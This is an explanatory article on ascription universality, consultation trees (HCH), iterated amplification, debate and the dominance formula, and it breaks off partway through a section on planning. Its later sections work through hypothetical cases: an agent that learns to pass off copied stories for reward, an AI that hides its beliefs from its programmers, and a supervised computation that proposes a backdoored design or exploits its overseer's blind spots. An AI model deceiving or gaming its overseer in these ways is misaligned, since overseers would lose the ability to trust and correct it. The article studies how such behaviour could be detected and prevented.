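# Ascription universality: testing whether a tree of human consultations knows everything a computation knows

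## Consultation trees and the question of what they know

Ascription universality is a proposed property of question-answering systems. Roughly, a system has it if an observer would trust the system's answers over any beliefs that one could reasonably ascribe to a computation of a given complexity. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed it in January 2019 in *Towards formalizing universality*. He mainly wanted to know whether the property holds for HCH, an imagined tree of people who answer questions by asking one another smaller questions. Two methods for training AI systems, iterated amplification and debate, depend on the hope that people who each understand a small piece of a problem can together handle the whole problem.

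HCH is older than ascription universality. Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) reposts an essay from 29 January 2016, and Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested the name, a recursive acronym for the title. In the 2019 post, Christiano thanked Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the debate proposal, for discussions of many of the ideas. He said he chose the awkward name "ascription universality" partly to keep better names free for better definitions. Companion posts explain what the property would be useful for. Rohin Shah devoted a whole issue of his Alignment Newsletter to the idea in January 2020, and Adam Shimi published a longer exposition that August.

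### A tree with ten consultations to spend

The definition of HCH starts with one person, whom Christiano calls Hugh. Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as he would if he had the same machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. A plainer name for HCH and its variants is "consultation tree", because questions branch out below the first Hugh and answers come back up to him.

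*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by Ought, a research organisation that studied such schemes, uses the multiplication problem 351 × 5,019 as its example. Suppose that each copy of Hugh has time for only one step of arithmetic (multiplying by a single digit, writing zeros on the end of a number or adding up a column) and that the whole tree has a budget of ten consultations. Under Ought's budget rule, a person who asks a sub-question sets how much of his own budget it may use, and he gets back whatever is unused.

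Hugh splits 351 into 300, 50 and 1. He asks a copy for 300 × 5,019 and allows him a few consultations of his own. The copy asks another copy for 3 × 5,019, gets 15,057, adds two zeros to the end and returns 1,505,700. That took two consultations. The same method gives 250,950 for 50 × 5,019 and takes two more. Hugh adds 1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019 to get 1,761,669, with six consultations left. He uses some of them to check the answer, asking a fresh copy to find the product another way. This copy asks for 351 × 5,000 (two consultations), 351 × 10 and 351 × 9, adds 1,755,000, 3,510 and 3,159, and returns the same number. The tree has used nine of its ten consultations, and nobody in it has done anything harder than multiply by nine or add three numbers.

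Christiano's original HCH has no budget, so if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the chain of copies grows forever and no one does any work. In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, Vaniver described a habit that avoids this, in which Hugh answers the questions he can and splits up the rest. Given a mathematical conjecture, for example, he asks copies to prove three lemmas that would settle it, and each copy either proves his lemma or asks for lemmas of his own. Another commenter, cousin_it, objected that a definition which refers to itself may have many solutions, some of them bad, such as a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. Christiano agreed that the definition doesn't pick out a single HCH when the chain of questions never ends. A finite budget solves this because each copy gets a smaller budget than the one who asked him, so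 the chain must end.

cousin_it proposed a consultation tree with ten levels, in which each person has a day to think and can ask ten questions. This comes to about 1.1 billion days of thought. Christiano guessed that a tree of this size could roughly get from no calculus to general relativity, though he added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

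What a tree can do also depends on how the people in it communicate. If they can exchange only short messages, the tree cannot even sort a million items, because nobody can show the list to the first person. Ought's solution is to use pointers, which are labels that stand for pieces of data and that people can pass on without opening. Ought notes that a tree with pointers can in principle carry out any computation, because each person can perform one step of a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run every program. A variant called Strong HCH also lets people send follow-up messages to a copy they have consulted before.

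Max-HCH is a variant in which a perfect optimizer replaces the imitated Hughs. It searches for the answer that Hugh would rate highest after consulting max-HCH himself. Hugh then only has to recognise a good proof, because the search finds it. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCH could probably be as capable as the optimizer inside it, while a tree built from a learned imitation of Hugh would probably be less capable than its predictor. But a search for whatever Hugh rates highest may also turn up answers that distort his judgement, so in *Towards formalizing universality* Christiano imagines restricting people to a range of inputs small enough that they behave reasonably on all of them.

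### Training a model to imitate the tree

Nobody can run a consultation tree with a billion copies of a human, but iterated amplification is a way to train one model to approximate it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the method as a loop between a human expert H and a model X. H takes a question, asks X several sub-questions and combines the replies into an answer. Training then adjusts X to predict the answers that H and X give together. At the start X answers at random, so H is in effect working alone. Once X has learned to reproduce H's easiest answers, H can use them to answer slightly harder questions, which X learns in turn. H and X together remain slightly more capable than X alone, and if all goes well the final model approximates "an exponentially large team of copies of H". Evan Hubinger's survey, *An overview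 of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), writes the human with access to a model M as Amp(M), and calls the version that trains M to copy Amp(M) imitative amplification.

The paper's example of a question too big for one person is the choice between two designs for a public transit system. H asks which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits again into construction, maintenance and disruption, and so on. Whoever combines the replies also has to decide how much each risk should count against each benefit, and the authors hope that X captures these value judgements along with the facts.

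Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on something much simpler, five algorithmic puzzles such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned these almost as fast as one trained directly on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure that splits up questions, depending on the puzzle, while direct training took tens of millions of examples. But a hand-written program did the splitting, and the researchers say the experiments do not show whether people can split up interesting real problems. They also point out that the finished model need not work the way the tree did. It may learn to treat a problem as a whole, which is often more efficient, so even a model that learned everything from a tree could reason in ways that nobody in the tree had used.

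### Debate before a human judge

Debate aims to reach as far as a consultation tree with far less human labour. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true thing, and training rewards each for winning. For example, when the question is where to go on holiday, one system, Alice, says Alaska and the other, Bob, says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The full case for either place is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and the judge sees only one path through it. If both sides play well, that path is evidence about the rest of the tree,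 just as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about how good their opening moves were.

A counting problem shows exactly how this works. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below about a billion, and the judge can do little more than add. Alice must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her figure for at least one of the halves is false too, and Bob picks a half where it is. They repeat the process on that half, and after thirty halvings they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues generalise this with a theorem from complexity theory. Through ideal debate, a judge who can only make quick (polynomial-time) checks can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a moderate amount of memory, however long they take. The class includes recursion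 over an exponentially large tree of moderate depth, so debate could in this sense match HCH. Irving and colleagues offer the theorem as an analogy, since real judges are people and real debaters are far from ideal.

For people, the proposal rests on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The 2018 paper calls this an empirical matter and reports only a small test, in which two programs argued over a handwritten digit by revealing pixels to a weak image classifier. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy with six pixels from 59.4% to 88.9%. A later paper, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), tested human judges with limited access to a source text and reports that they could discern the truth from debates in which the debaters quoted from it. Those judges could have understood the text if they had been given all of it, so the gap between them and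 the debaters was easier to close than one in which nobody can understand the expert's reasoning.

### Reasoning that works and that nobody can follow

Large enough teams of humans may be able to carry out any argument that comes in small, comprehensible steps. But Christiano worried in 2019 that some reasoning may work well and still be impossible for any number of humans to understand. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, illustrates what this might look like. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), it has an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any human's. A laboratory can check one of its predictions without learning what the program has learned about proteins in general.

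Computing power alone would not close the gap. A tree with pointers and an enormous budget could run AlphaFold by hand, one multiplication per person, and get the same output, but the people in it might still not know why the output deserved trust or what else followed from it. An enormous budget also should not be necessary. In a comment on *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano said he was aiming for results in which max-HCH with a budget of kn, for some constant k, is better informed than max-HCH with a budget of n. If k were 3, max-HCH with a budget of thirty consultations would be better informed than max-HCH with a budget of ten.

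This question matters a great deal to anyone who hopes that a deliberately limited system, safer than an unrestricted one, could carry out a world-altering task, meaning one whose success would change the overall risk from AI. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagines an AI that wants to build a particle accelerator in a certain way and defends the design with an inscrutable argument about physics. Its overseers can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse because they don't understand it and permanently give up a large space of things the AI could do. Restricting a system to plans that a consultation tree can follow is like refusing the design. The restriction loses little if trees can follow every plan that works, but otherwise it may rule out the plan that would have accomplished the task. It is also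 disputed whether a tree that knows enough could carry out the task itself.

Christiano only partly shared this hope. In the same interview he said the first developers of advanced AI could conceivably take their time, be picky about how they used it and still radically reshape the world. But he thought it much more likely that many other systems would be almost as good as theirs, and that they would have little time to spare.

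### Beliefs as expected values

Comparing what a tree knows with what a program knows requires a way to write beliefs down, and Christiano uses expected values. The expected value of a quantity is the average of its possible values, each weighted by the probability the believer gives it. For a yes-or-no question, yes counts as 1 and no as 0, so the expected value is the probability of yes. Let X be 1 if the passport for Bali arrives in time and 0 if it doesn't. A judge who thinks its arrival is 30% likely has the expectation 𝔼[X] = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, which may rise to 0.8 when Bob mentions the expedited service. The same method works for amounts, so someone who thinks a transit line has a 60% chance of costing $2 billion and a 40% chance of costing $3 billion has an expected cost of $2.4 billion.

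A complete set of beliefs is then an endless table with one number for each quantity someone might ask about. We can fill in the table for a consultation tree by asking it questions. A program that plays chess or predicts the shapes of proteins doesn't answer most such questions, so someone has to infer its beliefs from its behaviour or inner workings, a step called "ascription".

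## The definition of ascription universality, step by step

Ascription universality compares a table of beliefs for a question-answering system A, such as a consultation tree, with one for a computation C, such as a chess program. Christiano's definition specifies how to fill in each table and how to compare the two, and it lets A use more resources when C is more complex.

### Asking the tree what it believes

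We find out what A believes by asking it a question in a fixed language L, such as English with compound terms of any length, and taking the answer at face value. If someone asks a tree whether there are infinitely many twin primes (primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13) and it answers "probably, though it's hard to be sure", then that is the tree's belief about twin primes.

This would not work for every reasoner. It would miss the beliefs of a Spanish speaker questioned in English and get a liar's beliefs wrong. Christiano accepts these limits in *Towards formalizing universality* because people who want to supervise an AI with A's help need A's knowledge in a form they can read. Some questions may also be impossible to express in L, but A's answers to other questions can still reveal something of what it believes about them. For example, a tree with no word for friction could predict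 how far a sledge slides on ice and on gravel, which would show roughly what it believes about friction.

### Ascribing beliefs to a computation

C may answer questions misleadingly or not at all, so Christiano allows many other ascription procedures, of which he describes four kinds.

The simplest kind resembles the one for A. We give C questions in some encoding and take its outputs as its beliefs, or we work out which beliefs about hidden facts would explain those outputs. If a weather program forecasts a sudden drop in temperature for one town after another from west to east, we might say it believes that a cold front is coming.

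We can also treat C as trying to achieve something and ask what it would have to believe for its choices to make sense. For example, if a program outputs a move for a given chess position and we assume it is trying to win, we may infer that it believes Black wins a particular line of play, or that it follows a general rule such as "a pawn is worth three tempi" (a tempo is the time it takes to make one move).

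A third kind of procedure is based on how C's behaviour depends on the facts. Suppose C outputs 1 when its input is 113,327, and would have output 0 if this number had been composite. Then C in some sense knows that 113,327 is prime. If it only probably would have output 0, we can say it knows that the number is probably prime. But 113,327 is prime, so "if it had been composite" describes something impossible, and Christiano is unsure whether anyone can make such statements precise.

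Finally, we can apply any of these procedures to C under particular conditions, or to one part of C. A bilingual system that gives different answers in Spanish and English gets a separate set of beliefs for each language. If part of a program arranges data in memory to save time, we can ascribe to that part beliefs about how the rest of the program will use the data.

These procedures only define what A has to compete with, and nobody has to carry them out. Christiano does not try to find the one set of beliefs that C "really" has. Treating the chess program as trying to win gives a table of beliefs about the rules of chess, while treating it as trying to pass for a human player gives a table of beliefs about what humans would do. A has to do at least as well as both tables, and as well as stranger ones.

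A procedure counts as reasonable only if it does not do the hard work itself. For example, a procedure that proved theorems itself and credited them to a pocket calculator would be unreasonable, because the calculator contributed nothing to the proofs. Christiano relies on examples and gives no general criterion, and people disagree about whether one exists.

He can allow odd ascriptions because most are easy to compete with. In the comments on his post, he says that a procedure may even ascribe arbitrary fixed beliefs, such as beliefs about which operations please God, to a program that adds numbers. Nothing in the program makes these beliefs accurate, so an observer who hears about them has no reason to change her mind. C is hard to compete with only when it does work that makes its beliefs accurate.

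So the test is much stricter with A than with C, since it counts only what A says when asked but counts every belief that anyone could reasonably ascribe to C. This matters most if C is an AI that hides what it knows, because a procedure that examines its inner workings can still ascribe the hidden beliefs to it.

### Why A need not be more accurate on every question

It would be too strict to compare two tables by requiring A's number to be closer to the truth than C's for every quantity, because even a reasoner who knows strictly more than another would fail this test.

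Suppose a farmer wants to know whether there is water under a spot. Let X be 1 if there is water and 0 if there isn't. The farmer's own probability is 0.5. An electrical survey and a seismic survey each give the right result 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. A program receives only the electrical result, so its probability for water is 0.8 if the result is positive and 0.2 if it is negative.

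A consultation tree receives both results. Both surveys are positive with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if there is water and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if the ground is dry. Since water and dry ground were equally likely initially, two positive results raise the probability of water to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. If the surveys conflict, they cancel out and the tree answers 0.5. The table shows what happens over many such sites and includes a second tree that receives only the seismic result.

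| Electrical survey | Seismic survey | Share of all sites | Program (electrical only) | Tree (both surveys) | Tree (seismic only) | Share of these sites with water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 34% | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.8 | 94% |
| positive | negative | 16% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 50% |
| negative | positive | 16% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 50% |
| negative | negative | 34% | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 6% |

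At a site where the electrical survey is positive, the seismic survey is negative and there is water, the program's 0.8 is closer to the truth than the 0.5 of the tree, which has both surveys. The program was lucky, because the tree's extra information happened to be wrong. The program is closer to the truth at every site where the seismic survey is wrong, which is one site in five. The chance that the tree is closer at all ten of ten sites is therefore about 11%, and the chance that it is closer at all of a hundred sites is about two in ten billion.

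Still, the tree is clearly better informed. It knows everything the program knows and more, and its average squared error is about 0.12, compared with 0.16 for the program. Christiano makes the general point that even if two reasoners differ only in that one has learned an additional true fact, that fact will almost certainly push some of its beliefs in the wrong direction.

### The dominance formula

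Christiano therefore replaces accuracy with the trust of an observer. The observer is a third set of beliefs, written 𝔼, and in the example she is the farmer, who has not seen either survey but knows how reliable they are. Reasoner 1, with beliefs 𝔼¹, epistemically dominates reasoner 2, with beliefs 𝔼², for this observer if the following holds for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ:

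𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

X is whatever we want to know about, such as whether there is water. "Bounded" means that X always lies between two fixed numbers, which ensures that it has an average. Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²) is a piece of information about the two tables, for example "reasoner 1's number for water is above 0.7 and reasoner 2's is below 0.3". The vertical bar means "given that", so the left side is the observer's own estimate of X after she learns Φ.

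On the right side, 𝔼¹[X] is the number in reasoner 1's table. The observer may not know this number, so the right side is her best guess at it given Φ. The formula requires the two sides to be equal, so whatever she learns about the two reasoners, her best guess at X equals her best guess at reasoner 1's number. If she learns that reasoner 1's number is about x and reasoner 2's is about y, she expects X to be about x.

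The tree with both surveys passes. Suppose the farmer learns that the program's number is above 0.7, which means that the electrical survey was positive. Her own estimate becomes 0.8. At 68% of such sites the seismic survey is also positive and the tree answers 0.94, and at the other 32% it answers 0.5. The tree's average answer is 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.5, which is also 0.8. If she then learns that the tree's number is below 0.6, she knows that the surveys conflict, and her estimate and the tree's expected answer both fall to 0.5. She no longer gives any weight to the program's 0.8, because the tree's answer already takes the electrical survey into account.

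The equality would hold whatever else she learned about their numbers for water. In every row of the table, the tree's number equals the share of sites with water. Learning Φ rules out some rows, but the two columns are identical, so their averages over the remaining rows are still equal.

The tree with only the seismic survey fails, although it is as accurate as the program. If the farmer hears only about this tree, she trusts it fully, because both sides of the formula are 0.8 given that its number is above 0.7. But if she learns that the program's number is also above 0.7, her estimate rises to 0.94 while the tree's number is still 0.8. If she learns instead that the program's number is below 0.3, her estimate drops to 0.5 and the tree's number again stays at 0.8. The program's number gives her information that the tree's number doesn't. The program does not dominate this tree either,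 for the same reason, so it is possible for neither of two reasoners to dominate when each has information the other lacks.

However, reasoner 1 can dominate reasoner 2 without knowing more. A tree that received only the electrical result would always give the same number as the program, so it would pass. The formula is therefore closer to "at least as well informed" than to "better informed".

Because the definition covers every bounded quantity, a tree that reaches the right conclusion about the main question still fails to dominate the program if the program knows something else that the tree doesn't. Suppose a tree combines both surveys correctly but then discards the record of which result came from which survey. Its answers about water are as good as before. But when the surveys conflict, it can give only a probability of 0.5 that the electrical one was positive, while the program is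 certain whether it was. If the farmer learns this, she adopts the program's answer to that question, so the tree does not dominate the program.

The formula applies to descriptions of reasoners, not just their outputs. One program might count the 50,847,534 primes below a billion, and another might print that number because its author guessed it. The outputs are identical, but an observer who does not know the answer may reasonably trust only the program that counted. So a tree cannot gain an observer's trust just by having the right answers written into it.

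### Properties that count as nice

Christiano uses "nice" to mean roughly that Φ is simple to define and "open in the product topology". Each of the two sets of beliefs is an infinite table of numbers. A topology defines what it means for points to be near each other, and each point here is a pair of tables. A neighbourhood in the product topology restricts finitely many entries in the tables to intervals that exclude their endpoints, and leaves all other entries unrestricted. A property is open if every pair of tables that has it lies in some neighbourhood where every pair has it.

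If an open property holds, someone can confirm it by reading finitely many entries to finitely many decimal places. "The tree's number for water is above 0.7" is open. If the number is 0.71, reading it to two decimal places is enough to confirm the property. "The tree's number is exactly 0.8" is not open, because however many zeros someone reads after the 8, the next digit could be different. "Every number in the tree's table is above 0.1" is not open either, because nobody could finish checking an endless table. But "some number in the tree's table is above 0.9" is open, because finding one such entry confirms it.

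So Φ stands for information that an observer could actually get about two reasoners. This restriction often makes no difference. In the example, "between 0.79 and 0.81" picks out the same sites as "exactly 0.8". Christiano restricts Φ because of quantities that concern the reasoners themselves, such as whether the tree will answer "no" to a certain question. He regards continuity as the minimum that could keep such cases from producing a paradox, and he is not sure that the formula is exactly right.

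### How dominance relates to handing over decisions

Decision theorists use a similar condition to work out when it makes sense to let someone else choose. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, consider a principal who may delegate a decision to an agent. She totally trusts the agent if learning that its estimate of X is t or higher always brings her own estimate to t or higher as well. In the notation above:

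𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X] ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t

They build on an earlier theorem that she totally trusts the agent exactly when she would let it make any decision for her, provided that it shares her preferences.

A reasoner that dominates another also meets this weaker condition, at least when there are finitely many possible situations. If Φ is "reasoner 1's number for X is above t", then the right side of Christiano's formula is an average of numbers above t, and the left side must equal it, so the left side is above t too. An observer for whom a tree dominates some program would therefore also let the tree decide for her, if it shared her goals. But a reasoner can be totally trusted without dominating another, because total trust takes no account of what a second reasoner might add. For example, the farmer totally trusts the tree that has only the seismic survey on the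 question of water.

Total trust also allows an agent to be too cautious. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, the world is equally likely to be in state a or state b. The agent assigns probability 0.8 to a in state a, and probability 0.9 to b in state b. A bet on the right state wins 1 and a bet on the wrong state loses 1. The principal expects to gain nothing if she chooses the bet herself, and to gain 1 if the agent chooses, because it always picks the right state. She totally trusts the agent. But it assigns 0.8 to a only in state a, so hearing that number makes her certain of a. Her estimate is then 1 and the agent's is 0.8, which breaks Christiano's equality. A tree that was underconfident in this way would not dominate anything for her, even though she would be glad to let it decide.

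### Letting the tree grow with the computation

No fixed tree can dominate every computation, because computations can have arbitrarily sophisticated beliefs. This is true even if the tree and the computations all have the same data and differ only in how much they can infer from it. For example, a tree with a budget of a million consultations is itself a computation, and it may infer a great deal that a tree with a budget of a thousand could not.

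Christiano's solution uses a family of systems, written A[·], with a member A[C] for each computation C. The family is ascription universal, for an observer 𝔼 and a language L, if for every C the answers that A[C] gives in L dominate, for 𝔼, the beliefs that any reasonable procedure ascribes to C. The definition covers every computation, every reasonable ascription, every bounded quantity and every nice property. The observer and the language stay fixed, and a family that is universal for one observer may not be for another.

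The definition would be easy to satisfy if A[C] could be vastly larger than C, so Christiano wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful. He compares it to a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine with a modest slowdown. In the comments he explains that A must be better informed than any computation that is simple enough, but not necessarily every computation simpler than itself. He also hopes that A[A[C]], the system that dominates A[C], would be only a little larger than A[C]. Otherwise each layer of supervision would need far more resources than the one below it.

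### Idealized and practical versions

In the idealized version, A[C] depends only on how complex C is. Two different computations of the same complexity therefore get the same system, without any information about which one it must dominate. Christiano compensates by assuming perfect optimization. For example, he suggests that a debate of n rounds between perfect debaters might dominate any fast computation with n − 1 rounds of alternation. Alternation measures how often a problem switches between "there is a move" and "for every reply", as in the claim that White has a move after which, whatever Black does, White can give mate.

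A consultation tree can dominate a program it has never heard of only if it can somehow find what that program knows. One proposal in *Towards formalizing universality* shows how this could work. People in an HCH tree carry out two tasks, called Info and Answer. Info takes a piece of advice a and a question Q and scores how useful the advice is for that question. A perfect search then goes through all pieces of advice that are about as long as the description of C and picks the one with the highest score, a*. Answer takes Q and a* and produces the reply:

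A[C](Q) = Answer(Q, a*), where a* is the advice a that maximizes Info(a, Q)

The advice can be as long as C's code, so the search includes C itself, every other program of the same length, and every argument that would fit. The people in the tree have to recognise the best advice and know what to do with it, but they don't have to think of it themselves. Christiano wants HCH with advice and a budget of kn to dominate HCH with no advice and a budget of n, for some constant k above 1.

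Nobody can search through all strings of that length, so there is also a practical version in which the optimizer is limited and A[C] compensates by using C as a hint. Christiano is most interested in the case where C trains a neural network on a dataset and then runs it on new inputs. In a debate about this network, the debaters could train alongside it, share its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and activations (the numbers it computes as it handles an input), and point the judge to particular examples in the dataset. An HCH tree could instead use interpretability techniques, which are methods for studying what happens inside a network, and relate the results to the network's training data.

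Christiano does not expect any of these practical systems to be universal unless the corresponding idealized one is. We can therefore ask first whether a procedure would be universal if its optimization were perfect, and then whether shared weights or interpretability techniques are good enough to stand in for perfect optimization. He prefers to work on the idealized case first to set aside algorithmic difficulties. He also says that none of the systems he lists is plausibly universal without additional mechanisms, so even a proof that HCH is universal in the ideal case would leave a lot to invent.

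### Programs that work for reasons nobody knows

Since dominance depends on the observer's trust, it might seem that the tree can easily dominate even a program she doesn't understand. If a clever trick gives the program excellent beliefs but she has no reason to expect them to be excellent, she will ignore them and rely on the tree. If she does understand and trust the trick, the people in the tree can presumably use it themselves.

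Christiano replies that people often have good reason to trust a method they don't understand. He considers a C that starts with a set of labelled pictures, searches through simple programs until it finds one that predicts the labels well, and runs that program on a new picture. The observer may have no idea how the program works, but she expects it to be right about the new picture because it is simple and predicted the existing labels well.

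Suppose we replaced the electrical survey in the earlier example with a program of this kind. A search has produced a rule that predicts water from satellite pictures, and the rule is right 80% of the time for reasons no geologist can explain. All the numbers in the table would stay the same. A tree that ignored the rule because nobody understood it would be like the tree with only the seismic survey, and it would fail as soon as the farmer heard the rule's prediction.

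The tree has to match the program's intermediate beliefs as well as its predictions, if the program's record of success gives the observer reason to trust both. A simple picture classifier might "believe" that a new picture contains a certain curve that often appears in pictures of dogs. A sophisticated one might draw a long series of conclusions about the scene from assumptions that proved reliable on the training pictures. To match such beliefs, the tree has to understand what the program's heuristics imply about the scene, even if nobody has explained why the heuristics work.

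Searches for programs that work are so important here that Christiano considered defining universality for them alone. He kept the general definition partly because such a search can be buried inside a larger computation. In a large enough group of people, for instance, some ideas spread and others die out, and this selection could produce systems with beliefs that no member holds. He also found no way to simplify the definition by assuming that C is a search.

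### Choosing which computation to test

Evan Hubinger points out in *Nuances with ascription universality*, a reply to Christiano's posts, that the test is easy to apply to the wrong computation. If an AI system deceives its programmers, we can ascribe hidden beliefs to it by examining its reasoning. But we could replace the system with a lookup table that lists every input and the output the system would have given. The table would take the same harmful actions but do no reasoning for anyone to examine, so someone who looked only at its internal workings might conclude that it has no hidden beliefs.

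Hubinger does not expect real AI systems to be giant lookup tables. But most of the relevant computation can happen in training, before the finished system runs, especially when a powerful system trains a simpler one to reproduce its behaviour, as in one step of iterated amplification. He concludes that researchers who could see everything inside a finished network might still be unable to guarantee universality unless they could see into the training process just as fully.

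Christiano agreed that the training process is what matters. He replied that a lookup table is easy to dominate, and that any malicious reasoning that went into designing it doesn't count when we compare A with the table alone. The process that made the table may be much harder to dominate, so C should be that process. His original post treats selection the same way. Someone who searches through enough computations may eventually find one that happens to fool A. If this is a concern, C should be the whole search, not just the computation it found.

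Hubinger's post also describes ascription universality in a different way, as a kind of honesty. On this version, a system is universal if its explicit beliefs are as informative as any other beliefs we could ascribe to it. A LessWrong question, *What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?*, tests this version on a streetlight that turns on at dusk. If the light is on, the streetlight "believes" that it is dark, and there is nothing else to ascribe to it. It therefore passes Hubinger's test, but it would be useless for supervising an AI. Similarly, the tree with only the seismic survey could report everything it knows and still not dominate the program. Christiano nevertheless thought that Hubinger's version was probably the better approach in the long run, though a little harder to use in the arguments of his own post, and mentioned that Irving had been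 calling a similar property "belief closure".

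## What would follow if a tree passed the test

Christiano believes that the safety of iterated amplification depends largely on whether HCH is ascription universal, and he explains why in companion posts to *Towards formalizing universality*. In these posts he assumes the tree is universal and considers how people could use it to score an AI agent's actions, choose models of the world for a planning program, and look for hostile reasoning inside the tree itself.

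### Rewarding an agent that knows more than its judge

An overseer can train an agent by scoring its actions, since training makes high-scoring actions more common. Informed oversight is the problem of giving the right scores when the agent may know something relevant that the overseer doesn't. According to the online encyclopedia entry *Informed oversight* on Arbital, this is a serious obstacle to training by reward even if the overseer is smarter than the agent. In the entry's notation, an overseer B cares about a utility function U, which measures how good an action really is, and rewards the agent's action y with B(y). The agent will do its best to maximize U if B(y) is an "efficient" estimate of U(y) relative to the agent, which roughly means that the agent can't predict which actions the overseer overrates. If it can, it gets more reward by choosing those actions.

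For example, an agent that is supposed to write an original story may copy one from an obscure book. The agent knows where the story came from. The overseer may be a better reader and writer than the agent, but it might have to search every book ever printed to find the source.

Suppose a brilliant original story is worth 10 to us, an ordinary original story is worth 5, and a copied story is worth −20. The agent can write an ordinary story or copy a brilliant one. The overseer can't tell copies from originals, but it knows that few writers copy, so it gives every story a 2% chance of being a copy. The reward for the copied story is then 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−20) = 9.4, and the reward for the agent's own story is 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × (−20) = 4.5. The agent therefore learns to copy, and the true chance that one of its stories is a copy soon rises far above 2%.

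Making the overseer more suspicious of all stories doesn't help. If it assigns every story a 50% chance of being copied, the copied story scores −5 and the agent's own story scores −7.5, so the agent still does better by copying. The overseer has to know which stories are copies. A universal overseer would know this because the agent knows it, and would give −20 to the copy and 5 to the agent's own story.

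Christiano has a semi-formal argument that covers any pair of actions. Assume that there is a true utility function U and that the overseer can estimate it. The overseer gives each action a the reward

r(a) = 𝔼ᴬ[U(a)]

where 𝔼ᴬ stands for the overseer's beliefs. Assume also that the agent always chooses the action with the higher reward. If it chooses a₁ over a₂, then r(a₁) is higher than r(a₂), so the overseer expects a₁ to be better.

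Finally, assume that the overseer dominates the agent from our point of view, so that we are the observer in the dominance formula. Let X be U(a₁) − U(a₂), the amount by which a₁ is better than a₂. The agent's choice tells us that the overseer's expected value for X is above zero. By the formula, our own expected value for X equals our best guess at the overseer's:

𝔼[X | the agent chose a₁] = 𝔼[𝔼ᴬ[X] | the agent chose a₁] > 0

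So we too expect a₁ to be better than a₂. The same reasoning applies to every other action available to the agent, so we should expect it to have chosen the best one.

This conclusion still holds whatever else we might learn about the agent's beliefs. The ignorant overseer in the story example fails here. If we learned that the agent had taken its story from a certain book, we would value the story at −20, but the overseer's estimate would still be 9.4.

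Some of the assumptions are stronger than they look. U has to be something the overseer can answer questions about, and the reward has to be the overseer's sincere estimate of U for every action the agent might take. The overseer also has to dominate the process that trained the agent because, as *Nuances with ascription universality* explains, a finished system may no longer contain the reasoning that shaped it. Assuming that the agent always chooses the higher reward rules out distribution shift, where an agent meets situations unlike those it trained on and its learned behavior no longer works well. The conclusion also only compares the actions the agent can think of, so if all of them are harmful, we can expect it to choose the least harmful one.

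An overseer that knows too little can also make the agent less useful. If it gives high rewards only to actions whose benefits it can foresee, an agent that understands more has no incentive to use that extra understanding to help. A less careful competitor could then get better results from the same agent. A universal overseer would recognise the benefits of an action as well as its dangers. It would have to know the facts that the agent knows, but it wouldn't need to fully understand how the agent works.

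### When an agent tries to trick its overseer

In the comments on *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano gives two examples of how a computation C might try to trick the tree A[C] that supervises it. C might propose a computer design with a backdoor, a hidden weakness that lets an attacker take control. If the backdoor would work, A[C] knows about it. C might also exploit a predictable flaw in A's reasoning, such as a tendency to overlook certain kinds of consequences. A[C] would know about this flaw too, and Christiano says that if it kept reasoning the same way, it would in some sense endorse doing so.

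C can still succeed by luck, for instance by relying on an assumption that A considers silly but that turns out to be true. Universality rules out an expected advantage. If C is working toward a harmful outcome and A can't tell, C's doing so gives us no evidence that anything bad will happen. Christiano considers this guarantee much stronger than a fixed limit on the probability of failure.

He admits that it is weaker than knowing that C will fail. But he thinks it should be good enough, because people work on AI safety out of concern that something bad will happen, and a technique that answers the argument for this concern has dealt with the original problem. Bad things might still happen, and people should keep looking for other reasons to expect them.

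In his newsletter, Shah says he finds informed oversight the most convincing application of universality. The whole problem seems to him to be that the overseer doesn't know everything the agent knows, and universality fixes this directly. He considers informed oversight the main example of why universality matters.

### Planning with a learned model of the world

The agent in the story example learns directly from rewards which actions to take. In a model-based system, one part predicts the results of each action, another evaluates those results, and a planner searches for the actions with the best results. Christiano suggests that HCH, or a model trained to approximate it, could supply both the predictions and the evaluations by providing a range of possible world models and utility functions, each with a probability. The planner could be an ordinary algorithm such as Monte Carlo tree search,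 which tries many possible sequences of actions and explores the promising ones further.

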